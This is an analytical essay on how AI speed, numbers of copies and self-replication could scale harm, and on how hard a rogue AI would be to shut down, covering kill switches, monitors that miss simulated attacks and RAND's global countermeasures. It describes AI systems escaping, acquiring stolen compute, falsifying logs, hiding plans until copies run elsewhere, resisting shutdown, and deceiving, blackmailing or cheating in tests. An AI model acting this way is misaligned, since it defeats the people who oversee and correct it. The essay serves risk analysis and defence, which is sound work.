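| Speed of physical action | How quickly something moves, grows or gets built | Energy, materials and other people |

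A fast reaction time doesn't imply fast thinking. A housefly, for example, reacts faster than the person trying to swat it. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay on what AI assistants would need to react as people do, treats the time to a model's first token as a separate requirement. A model that writes 750 tokens a second but takes two seconds to start would be too slow to catch a dropped glass.

Many slow copies of a model can do more total work than one fast copy. One copy at 750 tokens a second produces about 65 million tokens a day. A hundred copies at 54 tokens a second produce about 467 million, although each thinks 14 times more slowly. The single fast copy would probably do better at a long proof in which every line depends on the one before, while the hundred slow copies would do better at searching thousands of company networks for a security vulnerability. Erdil thinks total computation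 is the better basis for comparing AI systems with people, and Dario Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses" similarly combines the number of copies with their speed.

Critch's plants are slower than people in every row of the table, which is partly why the image is so powerful. But his transistor figure could support at most a claim about serial thinking speed.

### How much of the work is thinking

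Faster thinking speeds up only the thinking part of a project. Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, of which 80 are spent thinking and 20 are spent waiting for things such as deliveries, laboratory results and replies. An AI system that thinks 100 times faster does the thinking in 0.8 days but still has to wait 20 days, so it finishes the project in 20.8 days, about 4.8 times as fast as the person.

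The general formula follows from the same steps. Call the original length of the project 1, and let p be the share of it that is thinking. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as it did before. If thinking becomes s times faster, the thinking takes p/s. The new length is therefore (1 − p) + p/s, and dividing the old length by the new one gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in the 1960s to show why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 5 for this project.

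| Share of the work that is thinking (p) | Overall speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if thinking is ten million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 million |

Whether AI systems think 100 times or ten million times faster changes the length of the 100-day project by only about 19 hours. The difference matters much more near the bottom of the table. For estimating how much harm speed could add, working out p for the particular harm is therefore more useful than studying transistor speeds.

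The formula treats the 20 slow days as fixed, but extra thought might reduce them. A chemist who can calculate which of ten compounds is most promising may only have to test that one. If extra thought cut the 20 days to 10, the project would take 10.8 days and the speed-up would be 9.3 times, above the formula's maximum of 5. In Yudkowsky's story, people use centuries of thought to make up for a lack of experiments. Sceptics reply that the world is too complicated for anyone to predict the results of most experiments, and that a plan which is 95 percent right often fails. How far thought can replace experiments probably varies a lot by field, since a codebreaker can check an answer on a computer but a drug developer has to wait to see how patients respond.

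### The energy cost of moving faster

Critics of Critch's argument point out that a fast mind cannot make machinery move at the same pace. The energy of a moving object, its kinetic energy, rises with the square of its speed:

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A machine needs 10,000 times the kinetic energy to move 100 times faster. A one-kilogram drone flying at 15 metres a second has about 110 joules of kinetic energy. At 1,500 metres a second, more than four times the speed of sound, it would have 1.1 million joules. Its motors would need about a million times the power, because they would also have to supply that energy in a hundredth of the time. A drone also has to aim, refuel and be repaired, and the AI system may have to steer it by radio because the system's computers are too heavy for the drone to carry.

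Communication has similar limits. A signal takes about 56 milliseconds to go from New York to London and back through optical fibre. To a mind running ten million times faster than a person's, that delay would feel like six and a half days. A worldwide AI system at that speed would be more like an empire that sends its orders by ship than like a single mind.

These limits rule out drones flying at 100 times their usual speed, but an AI system could do serious damage with machines that move normally. A military drone that needs a person to confirm each target may spend much of its time waiting. If an AI system took it over, the drone would fire much sooner without flying any faster. Likewise, the circuit breakers that an attacker opened in Ukraine needed no more energy than usual to open.

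Many harms also involve very little physical movement. An AI system that deletes a database, steals files or transfers money does nearly all the work inside computers, so p is close to 1 and the speed-up can be large. The speed-up will usually be less than s, because servers take time to respond and some intrusions depend on an employee opening an email.

An AI system cannot speed up a human's side of a conversation, but it can hold many conversations at once. A person who made ten-minute calls for eight hours a day would need three weeks to call 1,000 people, while 1,000 copies of an AI system could do it in ten minutes and hang up on anyone who seemed suspicious. Some people who defend the speed argument imagine an AI system earning money through online work, then founding a company and hiring staff to do physical tasks for it. Others doubt that this would stay secret for long, since people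 who received thousands of strange calls would probably mention them to each other. Parallel calls also don't shorten the months it can take to win a particular person's trust.

Competition gives people a reason to remove the slow steps. Suppose that 15 of the 20 slow days in the 100-day project are waits for human approval and the other five are physical work. With thinking at 100 times human speed, the project takes 20.8 days with the approvals and 5.8 without them, so dropping the approvals raises the overall speed-up from 4.8 times to 17 times. If the developer keeps the approvals, making the thinking another 100,000 times faster raises the speed-up only from 4.8 to 5. Once thinking is fast, almost all the speed a company or an army can still gain comes from removing people from the process. Aguirre lists this pressure to delegate among his reasons for expecting control to fail.

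The same arithmetic means that a required approval greatly slows an AI system, as long as the system cannot get around it. Defenders tend to keep such approvals in place. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses its Ultrafast service to respond to incidents, with the model reading logs and helping to prepare fixes, but that its engineers remain responsible for judging and deploying the fixes. An uncontrolled AI system causing the incident would not have to wait for anyone's approval.

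## Comparing an AI system with a population of people

An AI system can do more work by thinking faster or by running more copies. A company can run millions of copies, or instances, of a model from the same weights. Some people express the combined effect of speed and number of copies as a number of workers or the population of a country. These comparisons suggest that an AI system could do as much harm as a hostile state, but a country's population is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

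### The country of geniuses

The best-known version is Amodei's description of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (dated January 26 by Fortune, 2026). He assumes that the computers used to train a model could also run millions of copies of it, and he expected large enough clusters by about 2027. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where slow software or the physical world limited it. It would also be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and could do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments.

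Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world. In his scenario, this country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take.

It isn't clear whether Amodei's figure of 50 million already accounts for the AI's faster thinking. If it is a number of copies, each thinking ten times faster than a person, the country does the thinking of 500 million people. If it stands for 5 million copies at ten times human speed, multiplying by ten again counts the speed twice. This hardly matters for Amodei's purpose of getting readers to take the situation seriously, but it matters to anyone who quotes 50 million as an estimate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will be able to run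 about one million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Multiplying those figures also gives 50 million.

Fortune's paraphrase of the image, a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, overstates what copies of a single model would know. Each laureate would know things that the others did not. Fresh copies of one model all know the same things, so 50 million of them would be more like one very well-read person who could be in 50 million places at once.

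Some critics think the comparison understates AI. In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's earlier essay defining powerful AI, one critic objected that he seems to assume five to ten years of AI systems only a bit smarter than the smartest people. The critic expected far more intelligent systems, with vastly more energy and better computers. If the critic is right, no number of human workers would describe these systems well, because a crowd of average chess players does not play as well as a grandmaster.

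### Converting chips into workers

Estimates of this kind usually follow the same steps:

workers = (computation available ÷ computation one copy needs) × (hours a copy works each day ÷ 8) × (a copy's output per hour ÷ a person's)

OpenAI is a good example because it has disclosed how much power its computers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. About half of its computation that year went to running models for users, which is equivalent to roughly 870,000 H100s.

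The next step is to estimate how many copies each chip can run. An H100 can in theory perform 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, assume that chips running models achieve 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical speed, and estimate that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 10 percent of its theoretical speed, a chip performs about 198 trillion operations a second. If each token takes 250 billion operations, a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 12.5 trillion operations a second. Each chip can therefore run about 16 copies, and 870,000 chips can run about 14 million.

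A copy can work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so the 14 million copies can work as many hours as 42 million people. But a copy may get less done in an hour than a person. In software tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. If the usual figure is 310,000, a copy that writes 180,000 tokens an hour does 0.58 as much work per hour as a person, and the 14 million copies do the work of about 24 million people.

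The same calculation can be done with electricity use. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Half of that power, divided among these 24 million workers, is about 40 watts each, less than an old-fashioned light bulb uses.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Workers if the input is a third as large | Workers if it is three times as large |
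|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running models | 870,000 | 8 million | 72 million |
| Share of theoretical speed achieved | 10% | 8 million | 72 million |
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 72 million | 8 million |
| Tokens needed for an hour of a person's work | 310,000 | 72 million | 8 million |
| Hours worked per day | 24 | 8 million | Impossible |
| Tokens per second from each copy | 50 | 24 million | 24 million |

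In the last row, tripling each copy's speed also triples the computation it needs, so the same chips run a third as many copies and do the same total work. Estimating total work therefore requires both the number of copies and their speed.

The number of chips is much more certain than the other inputs, and Epoch AI's 90 percent range for it would change the answer by less than 30 percent. Using the figures from the three ranges above that give the fewest workers (5 percent, 600 billion operations and one million tokens) produces an estimate of about 1.6 million. Using the figures that give the most workers produces about 560 million.

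Denain and colleagues' own estimate, based on fewer chips (equivalent to 480,000 H100s), was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Part of the spread comes from how a day of human work is converted into tokens. If people think at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. METR's tests imply 2.4 to 24 million workers. An older method, which divides the available computation by the amount a human brain is thought to perform, gives only about 100,000.

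These calculations may also overestimate the number of copies because they leave out memory. A copy working through a long document can fill the chip's memory long before it reaches the chip's limit on calculation. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate, based on memory, that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. Half of one company's chips in 2025 are a small part of that supply, so 14 million copies is probably too many for agents doing long tasks with the largest models.

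The estimates apply only to tasks that the models can already do, so none of them means that AI could fill 24 million jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for an employee. If a worker must be able to do a whole job unaided, the models amounted to zero workers at Epoch AI, however many chips were available to run them.

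### What a larger workforce adds

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If each agent-workday is counted as one person's workday, the organisation had grown to about four times its size. But this ratio measures the agents' running time rather than their output, and OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as such figures. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An uncontrolled AI system would have no researcher to correct it, so a headcount might overstate its output by even more.

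Some work also cannot be divided. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In the speed-up formula, extra copies shorten only the part of a project that they can do in parallel.

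A standard economic model shows how quickly the returns to extra researchers can fall. Let L be the number of researchers and C the computation available for their experiments, both set to 1 today. If the two count equally,

pace of progress = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily researchers can replace computation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case where ρ is −0.2. With C fixed, a hundred times as many researchers speed up progress about 6 times, a million times as many speed it up about 24 times, and an unlimited number speed it up only about 30 times. The result depends heavily on ρ, which nobody can measure directly for a workforce of this size. Still, an uncontrolled AI system with many copies but little computing power for experiments would face the same kind of limit.

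Large groups also need to coordinate. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, while a team of 1,000 has 499,500. Organisations avoid most of these conversations by appointing managers, who can then become a bottleneck. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge of a project and share code and experiment records, without years of training or the months a new employee may need to become useful. He thinks this could produce a large but limited one-time gain.

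Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If three people check a plan and each independently has a 1 in 10 chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000. For three copies that share the blind spot causing the error, the chance is close to 1 in 10. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He adds that developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones by training the copies differently.

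### Why output is not yet harm

Amodei's imaginary country is alarming because of its skill, its speed and the uncertainty about what it wants. Its population alone would not be alarming, since South Korea has about 50 million people and few of its neighbours worry that it will take over the world. He argues that the imaginary country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world "if for some reason it chose to do so", and he calls that condition the key question, which the size of the population doesn't help to answer.

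He does try to answer it in other ways. He rejects the view that AI systems will simply do as they are told, because developers have already seen them deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably make them seek power, because he thinks the argument for it is vague and has many hidden assumptions. His own concern is that training produces strange behaviour that is hard to predict, and that some of it may be persistent and destructive. This is a reason to think the probability is above zero, but he doesn't estimate it.

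Amodei considers the lack of bodies the best objection to his claim about a takeover. He replies that the copies could control existing robots or help design new ones, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. He is right that lacking bodies doesn't make the copies harmless. But someone still has to own the robots or agree to do the work, and a country of 50 million people starts with territory, factories and an army that a new AI system would have to acquire.

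The number of copies matters more for some harms than for others. A million copies could examine a million company networks at once, so that kind of attack grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, but they could not make one factory produce weapons a million times faster. It also matters how many people already do the work. Twenty-four million workers would add less than 1 percent to the world's workforce. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, puts the number of researchers behind current AI progress between thousands and tens of thousands, so a few million capable copies would far outnumber them while barely changing the overall supply of workers.

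The sameness of the copies could limit the harm or make it worse. A security measure that stopped one copy might stop them all. But a person planning a large crime has to recruit accomplices, any of whom might refuse or go to the police, whereas if one copy of a model is willing to take part, most of the others may be too.

### Copies that spread by themselves

The conversion so far counts chips that a company controls and could switch off. An escaped AI system would have to find its own chips, so the size of its population would depend mainly on how much computing power it could obtain and keep.

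In the worked example, an escaped system obtains a thousand scattered servers, each with eight H100 chips. If all the generous assumptions above held, the servers could run about 130,000 copies and do the work of about 220,000 people. With a million chips, the same assumptions would give about 16 million copies doing the work of about 28 million people. These figures describe capacity and are not forecasts. They would be far lower if the model needed more memory or the servers' owners noticed.

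Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computation in 2025. Most of the remaining computing power has owners who are using it and would eventually notice if an escaped system took it. Falling prices may matter more than the amount of computing power outside these companies. Epoch AI estimates that a given level of AI performance has become about 13 times cheaper each year since 2023. At that rate, an escaped system with a fixed income could run about 13 times as many equally capable copies a year later.

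The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the improvement appeared "only in controlled, simplified environments". AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

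A 60 percent success rate on separate tasks is very different from a 60 percent chance of spreading. If replication took four steps, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success, a single attempt would work about 13 percent of the time. A system that could keep trying would do better, unless its failures alerted defenders. AISI's results are also for 2025 models, and newer ones may well be more capable.

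AISI says the harm from successful replication could range from a minor annoyance, like a particularly malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. It also warns that replication could be especially difficult to reverse, which is a reason to worry about a population of AI copies while it is still small.

### Training computation as a stand-in for danger

Lawmakers cannot count the copies of a model before its release, so they often start with the computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a cutoff of 10^26.

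Using training computation as a proxy has practical advantages. Developers can estimate the computation before training starts, but they can test for dangerous abilities only once they have a model. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, as Amodei and his co-founders documented in their early work on scaling laws. A high cutoff also spares small companies, because very large training runs are expensive.

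The amount of computation used to train a model gives some idea of how many copies its developer could run. A training run of 10^26 operations that lasted 100 days would need computers that perform about 1.2 × 10^19 useful operations a second. If each copy needs 12.5 trillion operations a second, as in the worked example, those computers could run roughly 900,000 copies after training. The number would probably be lower, since chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model.

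Better training methods weaken the proxy. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to produce a model of the same ability. Two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, developers could then match it with about 1.1 × 10^25. The second model would be just as dangerous but would fall well below California's cutoff. A fixed cutoff also covers more models as the industry grows. For one cutoff, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Raising the cutoff would reduce the number of models covered, but it would also exclude more of the models that efficient training had made capable.

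The other weakness of the cutoffs is that they don't count the computation used to run a model after training. Developers can use more of it to improve results, by letting the model reason for longer or by having many copies attempt the same problem and keeping the best answer. In the worked example, OpenAI's chips perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a day while serving users, so in a week they exceed the 10^26 operations of California's cutoff for training. Two models could have the same training computation even if one ran as a single copy and the other as 14 million.

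## Shutdown comparisons and what makes a system hard to turn off

An AI system's speed and number of copies would matter much less if people could switch it off as soon as it misbehaved. When officials at the UK's foreign ministry invited Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, to discuss AI, they asked him, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" In his essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, he answers that six properties can make a system hard to turn off.

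An AI system might resist being shut down, even if nobody intended it to, because it can usually get more of a task done if it keeps running. But people might also be unable to shut down a system that did nothing to stop them, just as fire crews can't switch off a wildfire. Sourbut concentrates on the practical obstacles to shutdown, most of which would remain even if developers learned to build systems that never resisted.

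### Six obstacles to pulling the plug

If something becomes powerful fast enough, people cannot turn it off in time, even if they have access to the switch. Sourbut calls this property rapidity. A flash flood, for example, can fill a valley before anyone has time to respond. It only has to be faster than the response, so a pandemic that spreads over weeks can be too fast for a government that takes months to act. The usual AI example is a system that helps build more capable successors, which then do the same, at a pace nobody can predict. Sourbut thinks faster shutdown mechanisms would help only a little in that case.

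People also act late when they don't see the danger, a problem Sourbut calls imperceptibility. Before a military coup, everyone knows that the generals have tanks, but few people know what they plan to do with them. Similarly, AI developers can test much of what a model can do, but they cannot yet reliably read its goals from its weights. Watching its behaviour gives no general guarantee either, because it may act differently in untested situations.

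Robustness means that no single failure stops the system. An insurgency without a central command can survive the arrest of any one leader. Software engineers aim for similar robustness, and they plan for someone pulling the power supply out of a machine. To shut down a system like this, people have to find and disable all of its parts. AI companies have good commercial reasons to make their services robust, so this obstacle can arise without any misbehaviour by the AI.

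Dependence means people would suffer if the system stopped. Sourbut's most extreme example is atmospheric oxygen. It killed almost all earlier life when photosynthesis first released it, and most living things now need it. People who rely on an AI system have a reason to oppose turning it off, so when someone asks "can't we just unplug it?", people may disagree about whether to do so. Sourbut expected dependence to cause the first practical difficulties with AI, and he thought emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as money.

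Some things are hard to shut down because they can fight back, a property Sourbut calls defence. A large company can fight back lawfully, with lawyers and public relations. An AI system might use cyberattacks, persuasion or weapons, or keep them in reserve as a deterrent. Defence is the property most closely tied to whether a system would resist, although an AI system could also benefit from legal protections its owner obtained for ordinary business reasons.

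The last property, expansionism, covers anything that copies itself or grows, such as an invasive weed. Sourbut gives it special attention because growth often brings the other properties with it. Weeds are easy to overlook while the patch is small, and once they have spread there is no single root to pull. People can sometimes halt the growth by removing whatever feeds it, but often they have to wait for that supply to run out or live with the spread. An escaped AI system could also expand if it found enough computing power to run its copies.

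Sourbut stresses that a system doesn't need all six properties, because enough of any one could make it nearly impossible to turn off. The list is useful for judging persistence, but it doesn't measure harm, and a persistent system may do a great deal of damage or hardly any. Dandelions, for example, are robust and expansionist enough to survive any government's attempt to eradicate them, but they are mostly a nuisance in lawns.

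### Worms, reactors and banks

Computer worms, programs that spread between machines by themselves, are a common comparison for an escaped AI system. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one that slowed many computers on the early internet until they were unusable, because it kept reinfecting them. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and persisted on some for years after Microsoft released a fix. WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world in May 2017. A security researcher found a web address in its code and registered it. The worm stopped whenever that address responded, so registering it largely halted the attack, but it did not decrypt the files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

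These worms show that software can outlast its author's control without being intelligent. But a worm is a small file that an ordinary computer can run, while a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, needs scarce hardware. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up one terabyte, and it would take 13 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. Most of the computers that WannaCry infected could not have run such a model. It would also be more than 300,000 times larger than a three-megabyte worm. Uploading it at 20 megabits a second, a plausible speed for a home connection, would take over four days, although a 10-gigabit connection at a data centre could do it in about 13 minutes.

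An AI system might get around this limit. *Can we just pull the plug?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that an escaped system could work out how to run much smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers. A system could also write and release an ordinary worm, which would keep spreading after people switched the AI system off.

A nuclear reactor can remain dangerous after a successful shutdown. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the core keeps decaying and giving off heat, at first several percent of the reactor's full output. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, 6 percent is 180 megawatts, enough to melt the core if the cooling fails. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out power to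 the cooling systems, and three cores melted.

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a more ordinary case of the same problem. Stopping an AI agent may not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make, and halting its changes to customer records doesn't correct the ones already made. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut agents off from the infrastructure running their models, because stopping the agents' own processes may not be enough.

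The reactor comparison is a good reason to plan for what happens after a shutdown, but it can't show how much danger an AI system would leave behind. Engineers can calculate a reactor's remaining heat at any moment, and they know it will fall. Passwords stolen by an AI system may stay useful for years, so the harm could keep growing after the system stopped.

A system can be hard to turn off because many others depend on it, as they do on a bank that is "too big to fail". The collapse of such a bank would do so much damage to everyone else that a government feels it has to save it. The US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September 2008, then rescued the insurer AIG a day later because it feared the effects of another collapse. A government might face a similar choice over whether to shut down an AI model that handled payments and hospital appointments for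 thousands of organisations.

The model's owner would also lose money by switching it off. Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build. A company that expected the government to keep its model running no matter what would have less reason to make the model safe, just as a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to avoid bad loans.

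Regulators can sometimes close a failed bank and transfer its deposits to another, so customers keep their money. Likewise, a hospital that could quickly switch to another company's AI model would lose little if the one it was using went offline. Switching would not help if officials distrusted every available model and had to shut them all down at once.

### Stopping an AI system everywhere

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a RAND paper, examines how the United States could respond to a rogue AI system that threatened a catastrophe and had spread, or was about to spread, around the world. It considers three measures that the country might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect, and excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

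The most drastic measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear warhead far above the ground. The pulse induces sudden voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field, and so the voltage, tenfold. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Bigger bombs would not help much, because the peak field stops growing above a certain yield.

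Each explosion would create a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

The United States would have to space out the explosions so the atmosphere could recover between them. Even then, the pulses might do more damage to power grids than to shielded servers. People could lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI system, while the system restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

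Vermeer's second measure is to shut down the internet so that the AI system could not spread further or coordinate its copies. One way to do this would be for all the largest network operators to withdraw, at the same time, the announcements that direct data between networks, which would make most of the internet unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all these companies, and most of them are probably based abroad.

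The government might have more success with the domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. An AI system could also skip the names and use the numerical addresses directly.

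People could also physically disconnect the internet. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic, and an AI system might need very little of it.

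All three methods would interrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment. They would also leave the AI system on every computer it already occupied, and people would have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The third measure is to use specialised AI tools against the rogue system. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another, "hunter/killer" AI, would find the system's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other measures, and they would do less damage to infrastructure, but they remain highly speculative. A hunter/killer might need a lot of independence to defeat its opponent, which could make it hard for people to control. Its main advantage is that its owners could run it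 on entire data centres, while the rogue system might have only the computers it could steal.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI system that has spread worldwide. He therefore thinks governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and above all prevent one. This is a good argument against relying on a last-minute technical fix. But Vermeer assumes from the start that the system is widely distributed and can survive without human maintenance, so his paper cannot show how likely that situation is. The need for scarce hardware is one reason to think it would be difficult for an AI system to reach that point.

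### The case that shutdown is feasible

Vermeer is much more optimistic about an AI system in a known location. He told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. The most capable models run mainly in large data centres, and the companies that operate them can also stop a model through software.

OpenAI announced a system of this kind, called Control Room, on November 9, 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works. A researcher's job, such as a training experiment, first registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the model produces nothing more for it, though the researcher's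 code keeps running.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that OpenAI has deployed a kill switch called Control Room across its research infrastructure. Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output. This prevents an AI system from escaping control by crashing the switch, but a harmless fault could also halt OpenAI's research. OpenAI says it already has tools to quickly shut down models that serve customers, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*.

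A shutdown switch is useful only if someone decides to use it. OpenAI has tried to make stopping the default, so that an employee can't keep a dangerous process running just by putting off a decision. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, when the company's monitoring flags a process as dangerous, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or the process stops. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company estimates the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the processes it monitors. That is a lot for a company that is usually short of chips, and it is some evidence against the view that AI companies will never give up revenue for safety.

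Detection is still unreliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. Running the same monitor again would therefore help with the 12 but probably not with the 20. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but that is the company's own judgment about an attack it had already studied.

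Other switches cut off something an AI system needs. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys. An operator can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and the narrower choices don't affect other users. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested to Hall that chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if it did not arrive. This might work even against a stolen copy of a model in an unknown building, but only if the copy ran on chips with the feature and could not forge the message.

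*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the available responses in escalating order, ending with cutting off the electricity.

| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
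| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system has computers abroad |

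They find that US officials could not lawfully carry out the last step quickly enough. In their example, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, while sending its owner false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, so a switch like Control Room would not help. The hardware is in one identifiable place, but officials would probably have to go through the courts to have it switched off.

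The failures on this ladder may be as correlated as the mistakes of identical copies. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could cause several of them at once, for example by falsifying its logs and persuading the people who would otherwise order a shutdown that nothing was wrong.

*Can we just pull the plug?* extends this argument, claiming that an AI system smarter than people would hide its plans until it had copies running elsewhere, so its operators would try to shut it down too late. To succeed, the system would have to avoid detection and find suitable hardware that people would not turn off. Anthropic's test suggests that some attacks can already evade a monitor. There is much weaker evidence that current systems can keep enough hardware for long, but an off switch designed for today's models may not stop a more capable one.

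### The price of switching off

The collateral cost of shutdown is the damage done by turning off a system or the infrastructure it runs on. People can easily mistake it for a measure of how dangerous the system is. Turning off a card payment network would do a lot of damage even if the network were perfectly safe, while turning off a very dangerous AI system on one isolated server might do almost none.

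A simple calculation shows how the two quantities fit together. Let q be the probability that an alarm is genuine, and H the harm that the system would do if the alarm was genuine and nobody acted. Suppose that a shutdown would prevent a share r of that harm and would have a collateral cost of C. Shutting the system down reduces the expected damage if

q × r × H > C, or equivalently q > C ÷ (r × H)

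The second form gives the confidence that people would need before they acted. The table uses invented figures.

| Situation | Harm if nobody acts (H) | Share prevented (r) | Collateral cost (C) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system in one data centre, with few users | $1 billion | 90% | $10 million | 1.1% |
| The same system after hospitals come to rely on it | $1 billion | 90% | $500 million | 56% |
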